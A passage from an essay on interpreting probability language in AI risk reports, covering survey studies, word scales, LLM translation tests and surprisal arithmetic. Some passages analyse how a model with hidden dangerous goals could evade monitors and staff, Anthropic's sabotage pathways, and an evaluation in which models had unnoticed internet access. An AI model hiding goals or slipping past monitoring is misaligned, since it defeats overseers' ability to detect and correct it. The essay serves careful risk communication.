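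In 1990, Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 such studies, covering 52 expressions. According to Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, different populations broadly agreed on most of the words. The exception was "possible", which averaged about 37%. Answers for it clustered near zero and near 50%, so very few people gave a figure close to the average.

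The pooled averages also show that people don't place opposite words symmetrically around 50%. If they did, the averages for each pair would add up to 100%, but "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85%, "improbable" and "probable" to 84%, and "very unlikely" and "very likely" to 93%. The American scale is symmetrical, with "unlikely" at 20–45% and "likely" at 55–80%, so it can't match ordinary usage at both ends.

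Averages hide how much individual readers differ, and that spread matters to someone relying on one report. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites survey research by the forecasting company Good Judgment in which readings of "distinct possibility" ran from 21% to 84%. Kent found almost the same range on his own board for "serious possibility". Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, used "distinct possibility" just before Russia invaded Ukraine.

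People agree much better on the order of the phrases. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzei, 2013) draws this conclusion from the early experiments, which also found that people give a phrase a wider range when somebody else uses it than when they use it themselves, apparently because they know that usage varies. A reader who takes "very low" to mean anything from 0.01% to 5% may therefore be reading sensibly, even if the writer meant a narrow range.

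### What moves the number when the word stays the same

Most of the surveys presented probability words on their own, but when a word describes a real event, the event changes how people read it. Henrion and Druzdzel mention that nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean quite different things by "uncommon", and that "unlikely" may mean one thing for an allergy to an antibiotic and another for death during an operation. Psychologists have distinguished several causes of this effect.

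The number a reader assigns to a probability word depends partly on the event's base rate, or how common the reader thinks the event is. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, in *Base Rate Effects on the Interpretations of Probability and Frequency Expressions* (1986), gave professional weather forecasters medical statements to interpret, and gave students pairs of forecasts that differed only in how common the event was. Participants gave the same word a higher number when the event was more common. The students' answers looked like an average of the word's usual meaning and the base rate. The effect was strong for words that express high or middling probabilities, such as "usually" and "possible", and much weaker for words that express low ones, such as "rarely".

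Because "very low" is a low term, the base rate should have only a modest effect on it in percentage points, but the effect can still be large as a proportion. Suppose two readers normally take "very low" to mean 2%, but one thinks an AI catastrophe has a 4% chance and the other 40%. If each gives the base rate a weight of only 5%, the first reader arrives at 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 4% = 2.1%, and the second at 3.9%, nearly double. Each result already includes part of the reader's prior, so combining it with that prior using Bayes' rule would count the prior twice.

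The severity of an event also affects the numbers people assign to probability words. Weber and Hilton found in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990) that both the perceived base rate and the seriousness of a condition affected these numbers in medical examples. The two effects are hard to separate because serious illnesses also tend to be rarer. In three studies in *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011), Harris and Corner varied how bad an outcome was while controlling for how common it was, and found that people gave the same phrase a higher number when the outcome was worse.

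On that evidence, readers will take a "very low" chance of catastrophe to be higher than a "very low" chance of a software fault. Writers have a reason to do the opposite and use the same words for a lower probability when the outcome is worse, because a catastrophe deserves attention at a probability that would be trivial for a software fault. Anthropic could reasonably call a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe "not negligible", and readers would take the phrase to mean a higher probability because the outcome is so severe. The experiments did not involve anything as bad as the disasters in these reports, so the size of the gap between what writers mean and what readers understand is a guess.

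Phrases also differ in which outcome they draw attention to. "There is some possibility that the treatment will help" directs attention to success, and "it is quite uncertain whether the treatment will help" directs it to failure. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people whether a friend with migraine should try a costly treatment described in one of these ways. About nine in ten recommended it when they read "some possibility", but only about a third did when they read "quite uncertain". People attach similar numbers to the two phrases, around 30%, so asking readers for a number would have missed most of that difference.

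Kent had noticed the same problem. In a footnote, he considered how to report a 30% chance of something important. In his table, that is "improbable", but he thought the word would convey "a much more negative attitude" than the writer intended, and that avoiding this would take a few more words.

Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" directs attention first to the catastrophe not happening, then to the chance that it will. Shortening the phrase therefore changes both its meaning and the response it encourages. A headline writer could encourage readers to relax by keeping only "very low", or to worry by keeping only "not negligible", and in either case claim to have quoted the company accurately. News stories that quoted all five words were less likely to mislead readers in this way than a summary would have been.

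Negative wording such as "not negligible" also makes people's numerical translations less precise, whatever its effect on the average, according to work by Smithson and others from 2012 that Petridis and colleagues describe. Wintle and others (2019) found the same in a larger sample of the general public, and also found that people's readings of negative expressions matched official guidelines less well. Nearly every safety assurance uses negative wording, because the desired outcome is that something doesn't happen.

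### Printing the range beside the word

A report can publish a table defining its probability words, as the IPCC does, to help readers interpret them as intended. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They gave more than 200 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the words were meant to convey. The answers differed markedly from the official ranges, even when people had the table in front of them. They were closer when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

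Budescu and colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). Readers generally read the sentences as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside the word again brought their readings closer to the guidelines.

When readers' interpretations of a safety assurance drift towards 50%, they overestimate the danger. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25%, for example, has overestimated a risk that the IPCC would put at no more than 10%. This runs against the usual worry that mild language makes the public complacent. But it may not hold for AI reports, because the drift can arise from people avoiding the ends of a percentage scale. The migraine study suggests that a reader can put down 25% in an experiment and still behave as if the event won't happen.

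The result does show where a definition has to go. If Anthropic published a table that fixed "very low" at 0.1% to 1%, most people who met the phrase in a news story would never see it, and many of those who did would not apply it. The words "very low (0.1% to 1%)" would at least have a chance of surviving a quotation. (Whether lay readers then understand the number is a separate problem, with its own experiments.)

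### Words for a change in risk

Developers also compare risks, as Anthropic did when it called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "higher than for previous models". Elsaesser and Henrion (2013), in *How much more probable is "much more probable"?*, tested how people describe changes in probability. They sent questionnaires to 25 technical staff at the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, and 19 returned usable answers. For each question, respondents saw an old and a new probability for an unnamed event and chose the phrase that best described the change, from "a little less likely" to "a great deal less likely", with matching phrases for increases.

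Elsaesser and Henrion compared three rules that could explain the 747 choices. A phrase might stand for a fixed ratio between the two probabilities, a fixed ratio between their odds, or a fixed difference in percentage points. The fixed difference fitted best, and boundaries based roughly on it matched 72% of the choices.

That is a bad rule for small risks. A fall from 5% to 1%, the example on the questionnaire, removes four fifths of the risk, but the fitted boundaries class it as "a little less likely" because it is only four percentage points. A risk that starts below about 6% can't become "somewhat less likely" even if it falls to zero. A rise from 0.1% to 9% would count as only "a little more likely", although the risk would be 90 times as large.

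The sample was small and highly educated, and the probabilities all lay between 1% and 99%. Elsaesser and Henrion warn that usage might be quite different outside that range. If usage is similar there, someone writing a risk report could honestly describe a tenfold increase as "slightly higher".

### Language models as translators

Many people who read a phrase like "very low but not negligible" will ask a chatbot what it means. Two studies from 2026 bear on how good the answer will be. One tested models on turning words into numbers, and the other tested them on the reverse.

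Petridis and colleagues gave 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", to 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They asked each model ten times for a whole number between 0 and 100, and compared the averages with those Mosteller and Youtz pooled from human studies. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They averaged about 51 for "possible", compared with 37 for people.

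The models also gave most of the other words higher numbers than people do. In the published sums for opposite pairs, the models' figures for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to about 96, which is 11 points more than the human figures. The difference is about 7 points for "improbable" and "probable", and about 3 for "very unlikely" and "very likely". The models' numbers seemed to exceed people's by about 2 points more for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues treat that gap as only suggestive.

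So a chatbot's reading of "very unlikely" is probably within a few percentage points of the average person's. That is close enough for weather forecasts but not for a catastrophe, where a few points can be larger than the entire risk. The design can't capture finer differences because the model can answer only in whole percentages. It has to report a one in ten thousand chance as either 0%, which means never, or 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

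Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word, and in a separate conversation asked the same model what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 did best, missing the original number by 4.5 points on average. Claude Opus 4.5 missed by 6.6 points and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Four small models (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B) did worse than always answering 50, which would give an average miss of 25 points. Someone using a small model can therefore get a much worse translation than someone using a large one, and can't tell from the wording of the reply.

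Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent, but the probabilities they gave were still too high. Sometimes it made the answers worse. When one small model was asked what probability "almost certain" denotes, its explanation discussed how often such an oddly punctuated phrase would appear in ordinary text, and its answer was 1%.

These tests all presented probability words on their own, whereas a report applies them to a particular claim. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and others (2024), who attached probability phrases to statements that a model believed or disbelieved. Models gave the same phrase a higher number when they believed the statement, and this distortion was much larger than in people. A chatbot asked to convert "very low but not negligible" risk from AI into a probability may therefore give a number that partly reflects its own opinion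 of AI risk, which the reader would mistake for a translation of Anthropic's words.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, studied the opposite task of putting probabilities into words, as a chatbot does when someone asks it to describe a table of percentages in plain language. They simulated forecasts with known probabilities, from 5% to 95%, and known amounts of uncertainty. For each forecast, nine models saw 100 sampled probabilities and chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood (from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain") and one of seven for the uncertainty. The forecasts concerned floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and the northern lights. The researchers ran every test ten times at each of ten levels of output randomness.

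Most of the models usually chose the same phrase for the same forecast, but they were much worse at matching their phrases to the numbers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored this match from 0 to 1 by checking whether higher probabilities got stronger words, with a penalty for leaving some words unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. The next best, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the rest scored lower. GPT-5.4's choices were off by an average of 8 percentage points from the ranges that experts and the IPCC assign to the phrases, while most of the other models' choices were off by 24 to 41. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood.

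The models were even worse at describing uncertainty. None scored above 0.40, although GPT-5.4 reached 0.57 with a different measure of uncertainty. They used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" almost regardless of the data. Giving them the statistics already worked out made no difference, which suggests that the errors come from word choice rather than arithmetic. A chatbot that describes all uncertainty in the same middling words will not help a reader separate the level of risk from the uncertainty about it in a rating such as Anthropic's "low" in August.

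Most of the nine models were small, and being forced to choose among phrases is unlike normal conversation. The penalty for unused words may also count sensible caution about cancer or floods against a model. GPT-5.4's result shows that a large model can do the likelihood half of the job well, at least for probabilities of 5% and above. Neither study tested Anthropic's phrase or probabilities below 1%, and neither gave a model a whole safety report to interpret.

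### The case for a standard scale in AI safety

In *AIS terminology proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Egg Syntax (2024) suggested that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in public documents and when discussing risk. Egg Syntax considers climate science a fair comparison because it has also had to explain probabilities to a public that includes many honestly confused people. The IPCC's terms have been used for thirty years in a bitter controversy, and scientists have revised the unclear ones. If both fields used the same terms, readers would not have to learn a new set of definitions for each.

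Egg Syntax thinks a plain number is better more often than not, and proposes the standard terms only for cases where a writer prefers words. Even then, the writer should put the number in brackets after the term instead of relying on a table elsewhere. The bracketed format worked best for Budescu and colleagues.

A commenter pointed out that the British government already uses the PHIA yardstick, whose ranges do not overlap. Egg Syntax preferred the IPCC's overlapping ranges for talking about risk, because a researcher more often wants to say "at least 66%" than "between 56% and 70%". The same reasoning applies to low risks, because the public mostly needs an upper limit from an assurance, and "very unlikely (0–10%)" gives one. Anthropic's "but not negligible" seems to be an attempt to add a lower limit, which none of the IPCC's low terms provide because their ranges all start at zero.

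Egg Syntax also raises the strongest objection to the idea, which is that AI researchers sometimes have to discuss risks more extreme than any of these terms can express. Egg Syntax answers that such risks call for actual numbers. That is sensible, but it means the scale is least useful for the most important assurances. A scale built for catastrophes would have to go down by factors of ten, with separate terms for one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. Without them, a developer could correctly call a risk "exceptionally unlikely" in two successive reports even if it had risen from 0.01% to 0.9% between them.

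A scale binds only the writers who adopt it. A directive requires American analysts to use theirs. In Britain, PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* applies the yardstick to every member of the profession who does such work, and under PHIA's common standards an analyst who uses other probability language should explain what it means. AI developers have accepted no such rule. Kent asked who would tell the director of central intelligence that a phrase the director had just written was not permissible, and his experience suggests that even an organisation's own staff will not keep to a vocabulary unless somebody senior enforces it.

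Adopting a scale would still help the writers themselves. PHIA has a yardstick partly to make analysts form a clear judgment, which is harder to avoid when each word has a range attached. With a scale, Kent's board would have discovered its disagreement before it published the Yugoslav estimate, since a member who thought the chance was 20% could not have signed a sentence that meant 65%. PHIA prefers words to exact percentages because it wants to avoid false precision. Ranges also address that worry, since a range such as 0.1% to 1% doesn't imply much precision.

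Until a developer adopts a scale, a reader who borrows one is guessing. If a reader treats Anthropic's "very low" as equivalent to "very unlikely", the chance of catastrophe is between zero and 10% by the IPCC's definition and between 5% and 20% by ODNI's. Anthropic very probably meant neither, and a reader who used ODNI's scale would take a reassurance to mean at least a one in twenty chance of catastrophe.

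## Surprise as a scale for translating assurances

None of the word scales has an entry for "we would be surprised if", although the phrase suits a safety report and anyone can understand it. Surprise also has a mathematical definition, so a reader can convert the phrase into a probability without a table written by a committee. But the mathematical quantity only partly matches the feeling of surprise.

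### Coin flips and thirty-sided dice

The surprisal of an event with probability p is

s = −log p

An event that is certain has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal rises without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The base of the logarithm sets the unit. In base 2 the unit is the bit, which is the surprisal of a fair coin landing heads. An event with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because it is as improbable as three heads in a row. In base e (about 2.718), the unit is the surprisal of an event with a probability of 1/e, or about 37%, and equals about 1.44 bits.

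Hamish Todd, in *BOO to Probability and percentages, YAY to Surprise!*, proposes that people use the natural unit in ordinary conversation and call it one "surprise". He would mail every household a thirty-sided die with the numbers 1 to 11 coloured green. One surprise is a green roll, which has a chance of 11/30, very close to 1/e, and two surprises is two green rolls in a row. People asked how surprised they would be if a party lost the next election would answer with the number of green rolls in a row that would surprise them as much.

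| Surprises | Probability, e^(−s) | Same thing in coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 7.2 |
| 7 | 0.09% | 10.1 |

Whole numbers of heads are easier to picture. Seven heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 128, or 0.8%. Ten in a row is about 0.1%, and twenty is about one in a million.

Todd argues that people feel surprise but don't feel percentages. He also thinks that people want to add any numbers they see, which is often a mistake with percentages and often right with surprises. A reply to his post doubts this diagnosis. Someone who turns five 20% chances into a certainty may just want to win an argument. (The real chance that at least one of five independent 20% events happens is 67%.)

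Two details in the post need correcting. Todd gives the surprise of a coin landing heads as 0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm. His die example uses the natural logarithm, which gives 0.69. He also treats "log-odds" as another name for surprise. The two are nearly the same for a 5% event, where the surprise is 3.00 and the logarithm of the odds against it is 2.94. For a 50% event, the surprise is 0.69 and the log-odds are 0.

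The difference matters for Bayes' rule, which, as Todd says, becomes addition and subtraction. The surprise of a claim after some evidence is its surprise before, plus the surprise of the evidence if the claim is true, minus the surprise of the evidence overall. The journalist started from a 4% chance of danger (3.22 surprises). On her figures, the company would print its assurance for 45% of dangerous models (0.80 surprises) and for 88% of all models (0.13). That gives 3.22 + 0.80 − 0.13 = 3.89 surprises, or about 2%, the same answer as before. But she had to work out the 88%, which the odds version of the rule lets her skip, so surprises are better for describing a belief than for updating it.

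### From a phrase to a number

A reader with only a phrase to go on can use the scale like this:

1. Name the event, including the harm, the models and the period.
2. Ask how many heads in a row, from a coin known to be fair, would surprise the report's authors as much as the event would.
3. Start from 1 and halve it once for each head.
4. Test the answer against a bet, and change the number of heads if the bet looks lopsided.

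The bet comes from Andrew Critch's *Credence*, a guide for people who find it awkward to put numbers on their beliefs. Critch defines someone as 90% sure that Joe is at a party if they would rather bet on Joe being there than on a roulette wheel that wins 89% of the time, but would rather bet on a wheel that wins 91% of the time than on Joe. A jar of marbles works as well as a wheel. Both bets offer the same prize, so the choice doesn't depend on how rich or cautious the person is, whereas the amount they would stake does.

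Suppose a report says "we would be surprised if this model had dangerous goals", and a reader judges that this means about as surprised as by four heads in a row, or about 6%. To check this, she imagines offering the authors a choice between two bets for the same prize. The first wins if the model turns out to have dangerous goals, and the second wins if they draw one of 6 marked marbles from a jar of 100. If she thinks they would choose the jar, 6% is too high, so she tries 3 marked marbles, then 1. She stops when she can't guess which bet they would choose. Critch recommends giving a range when neighbouring values are too close to tell apart, and here the range will usually be wide.

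A prize is worth little to someone living through a catastrophe, so it helps to imagine betting on something that people could establish while life goes on as normal, such as an independent inquiry confirming within a year that the model had sabotaged its developer's work. But that is a different event with a different probability, so the reader has to go back to the first step.

Two careful readers can follow all four steps and reach very different probabilities. For "we would be surprised if", one might settle on three heads (12.5%) and the other on eight (0.4%), a factor of 32. The gap can be even wider for "very low but not negligible". The first reader reasons that people call a risk "not negligible" when they would take precautions against it in daily life, and chooses five heads, or 3%. The second reasons that any responsible company would refuse to neglect a catastrophe at far lower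 odds, and chooses twelve, or 1 in 4,096, which is lower by a factor of 128. By following the steps, the readers have at least learned that they disagree about what makes a catastrophe negligible.

Medicine provides some evidence of how often an event happens after honest experts say it would surprise them. Doctors who want to identify patients near the end of life ask themselves the "Surprise Question": would I be surprised if this patient died within the next 12 months? *Observational study of agreement between attending and trainee physicians* compared the answers with what happened to 417 patients, of whom 38% died. When a senior doctor said "yes, I would be surprised", the chance of death was still about 14%. When a senior doctor and a trainee both said so, it was 8.3%. In coin flips, 14% is the chance of slightly fewer than three heads in a row, and 8.3% is between three and four.

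These patients were very ill, so the 14% doesn't carry over to AI. The change in the odds is more informative. When one senior doctor answered "yes," the odds of death were a little over a quarter of those for the whole group, and when two doctors agreed, the odds were about a seventh. Doctors also learn within a year whether they were right, but evaluators of catastrophic risk mostly don't. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (2024) pooled 56 groups totaling 68,829 patients and found that clinicians had answered "not surprised" for only about 69% of those who died.

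Evaluators who stated their surprises as numbers would also build a record that others could score. Another reply to Todd's post notes that if each forecaster's penalty is the surprisal of whatever happens, forecasters do best on average by reporting their true beliefs. Suppose an evaluator believes a certain kind of incident has a 5% chance of happening. If she reports 5%, her expected penalty is 0.20 surprises. If she reports 0.1% to sound reassuring, it is 0.35, because her penalty is 6.9 in the one case in twenty when the incident happens. This could work for incidents during testing, which are common enough to count, but not for catastrophes.

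The procedure gives only the reader's guess at the writer's probability. Critch mentions experiments in which people who said they were 99% sure were right 40% of the time, so even a perfect guess at that probability could be a bad estimate of the risk.

### Adding the steps

Adding surprises is most useful when a harm happens only if several things go wrong. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model has dangerous goals (4 surprises, or 1.8%), that the monitors miss what it does (2 surprises, or 13.5%) and that the staff don't notice in some other way (1 surprise, or 37%). If the steps are independent, the total is 7 surprises, or 0.09%. Few people could judge 0.09% directly, but they deal with probabilities the size of the other three in ordinary life.

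If the steps depend on each other, the reader must add the surprise of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. A model that has kept dangerous goals through training and testing is probably good at hiding them. With such a model, a miss by the monitors might count as only half a surprise (a 61% chance), and a miss by the staff as only a quarter (78%). The total is then 4.75 surprises, or 0.87%, more than nine times the earlier figure.

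Anthropic's August *Risk Report* is open to this problem. It splits each part of the risk into the chance that the misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The company concedes that if its first claim is false, and its models can act covertly, many of its other claims fail too. Mowshowitz objects in particular to the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from widespread misalignment that nobody knows about. Such misalignment has by definition escaped detection, so he thinks the safeguards have probably not limited it. In his view, Anthropic should have estimated the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent on the assumption that the misalignment had occurred.

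Repeated chances of detection raise the same difficulty. In Mowshowitz's summary, one of Anthropic's arguments is that a model would have to think about sabotage so often that somebody would catch it at least once. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of being noticed, escaping 50 times would be worth 11 surprises, or about 1 in 70,000. But one blind spot can hide every attempt. An Anthropic evaluation left models with unintended internet access 141,006 times, and nobody noticed. Even with an independent one in a thousand chance of noticing each time, that outcome would have been worth 141 surprises, or about 200 heads in a row. The misses had a common cause, so counting them separately would have produced absurd confidence that somebody would notice.

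The same reply to Todd points out that alternatives need a different calculation. The chance of rolling a 1 or a 2 on a die is the sum of their probabilities, not of their surprises. Rolling a 1 is worth 1.8 surprises, as is rolling a 2, but rolling either is worth only 1.1. Anthropic's eight pathways to sabotage are also alternatives. If each is worth 7 surprises, and they rarely overlap, the chance that at least one occurs is about 0.7%, or 5 surprises. A report can therefore give strong reassurance about each pathway but noticeably weaker reassurance that none will occur.

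### Shackle, Spohn and "it would not surprise us"

The English economist George Shackle based a theory of decision-making on surprise in the 1940s and set it out at length in *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs* (1961). He thought probability suited repeated trials, such as throws of a die, but not one-off choices, such as whether to build a factory. He replaced it with "potential surprise", the surprise a person expects to feel if something happens. It runs from zero, for whatever seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for whatever seems impossible.

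Unlike probability, potential surprise has no fixed total to divide among rival outcomes. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so a person who thinks of a new possibility has to take some probability away from the old ones. With potential surprise, at least one outcome must have zero surprise, but several or all of them can. An event and its opposite can therefore both be unsurprising. For example, neither conviction nor acquittal would surprise someone waiting for the verdict in an evenly balanced trial.

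For this reason, "it would not surprise us if the model had crossed the threshold" does not mean that the model has probably crossed it. The sentence assigns zero potential surprise to a crossing but leaves open the possibility that the model has not crossed. To convey "likely", the evaluators would have to add that they would be surprised if the model had *not* crossed the threshold. In Todd's formula, a surprisal of zero corresponds to a probability of 100%, so entering "no surprise" as zero would wrongly turn the phrase into a claim of certainty. Converting probabilities into surprises on his scale instead shows what the phrase allows. A 30% event is worth 1.2 surprises and its opposite 0.4, and most people would find neither surprising.

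A reader can check for this by asking about both outcomes. The study protocol *An online international comparison of thresholds for triggering a negative response* describes a plan to ask family doctors both the Surprise Question and its reverse, whether they would be surprised if the patient were still alive after 12 months. A doctor who answers "no" to both considers either outcome plausible. If an AI report gives only one of the two answers, the reader has to guess the other.

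Doctors do not all use "not surprised" as Shackle would. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* describes the question as a way to ask whether death is possible, rather than likely. In *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*, however, family doctors in six European countries answered the question for 20 invented patients and also estimated each patient's chance of death as a percentage. The 250 doctors who completed at least 15 cases consistently said they would not be surprised by a death only when they put its chance above 49.8%, on average. For these doctors, "not surprised" meant something near "likely". The standard deviation was almost 23 percentage points, so thresholds of 27% and 73% were both ordinary. Each doctor also gave inconsistent answers within a range of probabilities, which was 17 points wide on average.

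Wolfgang Spohn, a German philosopher, gave a theory of this kind a precise arithmetic in the 1980s. In his ranking theory every proposition gets a rank, usually a whole number, that measures how firmly a person disbelieves it. Rank 0 means that she doesn't disbelieve it at all. A proposition and its opposite can both have rank 0, as in Shackle's theory, and then she has no opinion. They can't both have a rank above 0. Two rules do most of the work:

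rank(A or B) = the smaller of rank(A) and rank(B)

rank(A and B) = rank(A) + rank(B given A)

The second rule is the same as the rule for adding surprisals, including the allowance for dependence. But Shackle held that a chain of events is only as surprising as its most surprising event. On his view, a harm that needed three unlikely steps would be no harder to believe than one that needed only the least likely of the three.

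Ranks behave like orders of magnitude. If each rank stands for a factor of ten, rank 3 is roughly one in a thousand and rank 6 roughly one in a million. This also explains the first rule, since adding a one in a million chance to a one in a thousand chance leaves it about one in a thousand. (The rule breaks down when there are many alternatives of the same size. A thousand separate one in a million chances come to about one in a thousand, but their combined rank would still be 6.)

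A ranking of this kind would supply the factor-of-ten steps that the official word scales lack at the low end. It would also clearly separate the two surprise phrases. "It would not surprise us" is rank 0, which covers everything from about one in ten up to certainty. "We would be surprised" could be any rank from 1 upward, unless the authors say how surprised they would be.

### What else makes an event surprising

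All of this assumes that people's surprise follows their probabilities, which it often does. *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) reviewed decades of experiments and found good support for surprise rising with unexpectedness. In one study of quiz questions, people's surprise at the right answers had an average correlation of 0.78 with how unexpected those answers were, as measured by the confidence they had stated beforehand.

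A 2003 experiment by Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren shows that a more probable outcome can also be more surprising. Participants read about Erik, a runner with two laps left in a 5,000-metre race. Some read that all the runners were bunched together, and on average they put his chance of winning at 14.1%. Others read that he was second, far ahead of everyone but the leader, and gave him 37.4%. On Todd's scale, a win for Erik is worth 2.0 surprises from the bunch and 1.0 from second place. Yet participants rated it slightly more surprising from second place, at 4.16 out of 5 against 3.96. Teigen and Keren concluded that surprise depends on the contrast between what happens and what people expected. A win for Erik stands out more when another runner is the clear favourite.

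Maguire, Maguire and Keane (2011) offer another explanation in *Making Sense of Surprise*: an event surprises people when they have trouble fitting it into their picture of the situation. Students told that it rains one day a week put the chance of rain tomorrow at 15% and rated how surprising it would be at 2.6 out of 7. Students told that high pressure would bring clear, sunny weather over the next few days put the chance at 16%, but rated the surprise at 5.2. Rain is harder to reconcile with a forecast of sunshine than with the statement that it rains one day a week.

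Those averages exclude the 23 of 84 students who, when told that it rains one day a week, put the chance of rain above 20%. In *Investigating the Difference between Surprise and Probability Judgments* (Maguire and Maguire, 2009), these students averaged 61%, and three said 90%. The right answer is one in seven, or about 14%. Maguire and Maguire think these students were reporting how well rain fitted the description, which is closer to a lack of surprise than to a probability. More than a quarter of the students made this mistake with a sentence much simpler than those in a risk report.

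Being given an explanation also lowers surprise. In a further experiment by Maguire and colleagues, 52 students read about Anna, who sets her alarm for seven before a job interview. Across 16 such stories, students rated their surprise at the unexpected outcome (in Anna's case, the alarm doesn't ring) at 4.95 out of 7. When the story also gave a cause, such as a power cut in the night, the rating fell to 4.46. A power cut and a silent alarm together can't be more probable than a silent alarm alone, yet students found the combination less surprising. When other students had to think up a cause themselves, their surprise hardly changed.

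Maguire and colleagues then tested the two explanations against each other. Surprise fell as probability rose, with a correlation of −0.52, but contrast with the expected outcome had no statistically significant relation to surprise. That counts against Teigen and Keren, though the test used only 16 stories. Reisenzein and colleagues call the evidence that difficulty of explanation affects surprise "inconclusive". Neither theory is established, but both sets of results show that events of similar probability can differ greatly in how surprising they feel.

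Writers and readers of a safety report are therefore likely to feel different amounts of surprise at the same risk. Writers who have spent months on a specific argument that their model is safe are like the students with the sunny forecast, and a failure may surprise them mainly because it would contradict that argument. Readers who think that "AI models sometimes misbehave" are like the students told that it rains one day a week. A report that describes in detail how a model could plant a security hole also gives readers an explanation for sabotage, which may make sabotage feel less surprising even though the detailed story is less probable than sabotage in general.

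### One in a thousand and one in a million

Surprisal separates these two chances clearly, at 10 heads and 20. Feelings probably don't. Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso (2004), in *Modeling Forms of Surprise in Artificial Agents*, asked ten people for their probabilities and their surprise in 20 short scenarios about elections and sports. People felt no surprise when the most likely outcome happened, even if its chance was only 40%. Macedo and colleagues compared the ratings with several formulas, and the best match was

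surprise = log2(1 + P(most likely outcome) − P(actual outcome))

This score has a maximum of 1. With two possible outcomes, an outcome with a 5% chance scores 0.926, a one-in-a-thousand outcome scores 0.9986, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores 0.999999. The last two differ by about 0.0014, which is too small a difference for anyone to report.

The study was tiny, and the smallest chance in its published examples is 5%, so applying the formula to a one-in-a-million chance is an extrapolation. Macedo and colleagues left surprisal out of the comparison because its values go beyond the range of the human ratings. They could still have calculated its correlation with the ratings, so the study doesn't show that surprisal fits worse. But none of these experiments gives any reason to think people can feel the difference.

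Long runs of heads also distort the scale by making people suspect the coin. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that 30 flips are exactly as likely to give 30 zeros as any particular mixed sequence of zeros and ones, but only the zeros are startling, because they suggest that something other than chance produced them. When the Bulgarian national lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row in 2009, there was an inquiry even though officials insisted that manipulation was impossible. A person who imagines 20 heads in a row will suspect the coin in the same way. If she began with a 1 in 10,000 suspicion that it had two heads, 10 heads in a row would raise this to about 9%, and 20 would raise it to about 99%. By then her surprise is mostly about the coin, because it is hard to feel that the coin is fair even though the procedure stipulates it.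 Imagining marbles is no easier, since hardly anyone can picture one marked marble in a million well enough to choose it over one in a thousand.

Breaking the event into steps partly solves this problem, because the surprise of each step can then be small enough to judge, provided that the reader allows for dependence between steps. Without such steps, a reader who judges "very low but not negligible" to be as surprising as 15 heads in a row should write down only "below about one in a thousand", which is about 10 heads, because feeling alone can't support the other five.

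## Calculating a number from the tests behind the words

Hardly anyone can intuitively distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million, but a reader can sometimes calculate the probability. If a report gives the number of trials, how often the testers' methods catch a real problem, or the claims its conclusion depends on, the reader can work from those instead of the adjectives.

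### No cases in n trials

Suppose testers run 300 trials and write that they "observed no cases" of some harmful behaviour. If the behaviour has probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To put an upper limit on p, look for the rate at which a clean run would be an unlikely piece of luck. Statisticians usually set "unlikely" at 5%:

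(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

When an event never occurs in a set of trials, the rule of three estimates an upper limit on its probability by dividing 3 by the number of trials. No cases in 300 trials gives an upper limit of 1% (0.99% without the approximation). If the true probability were at that limit, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. A stricter limit, which reduces that chance to 1%, uses 4.6 instead of 3.

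The rule gives an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. A rate of 1% would produce 300 trials with no cases about one time in twenty, so the testers have grounds to reject any higher rate, but they have no evidence that the rate is close to 1%. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, and would put the chance of a case on the next trial at 1 in 302. Someone with good reason to think the behaviour rare would estimate a lower chance.

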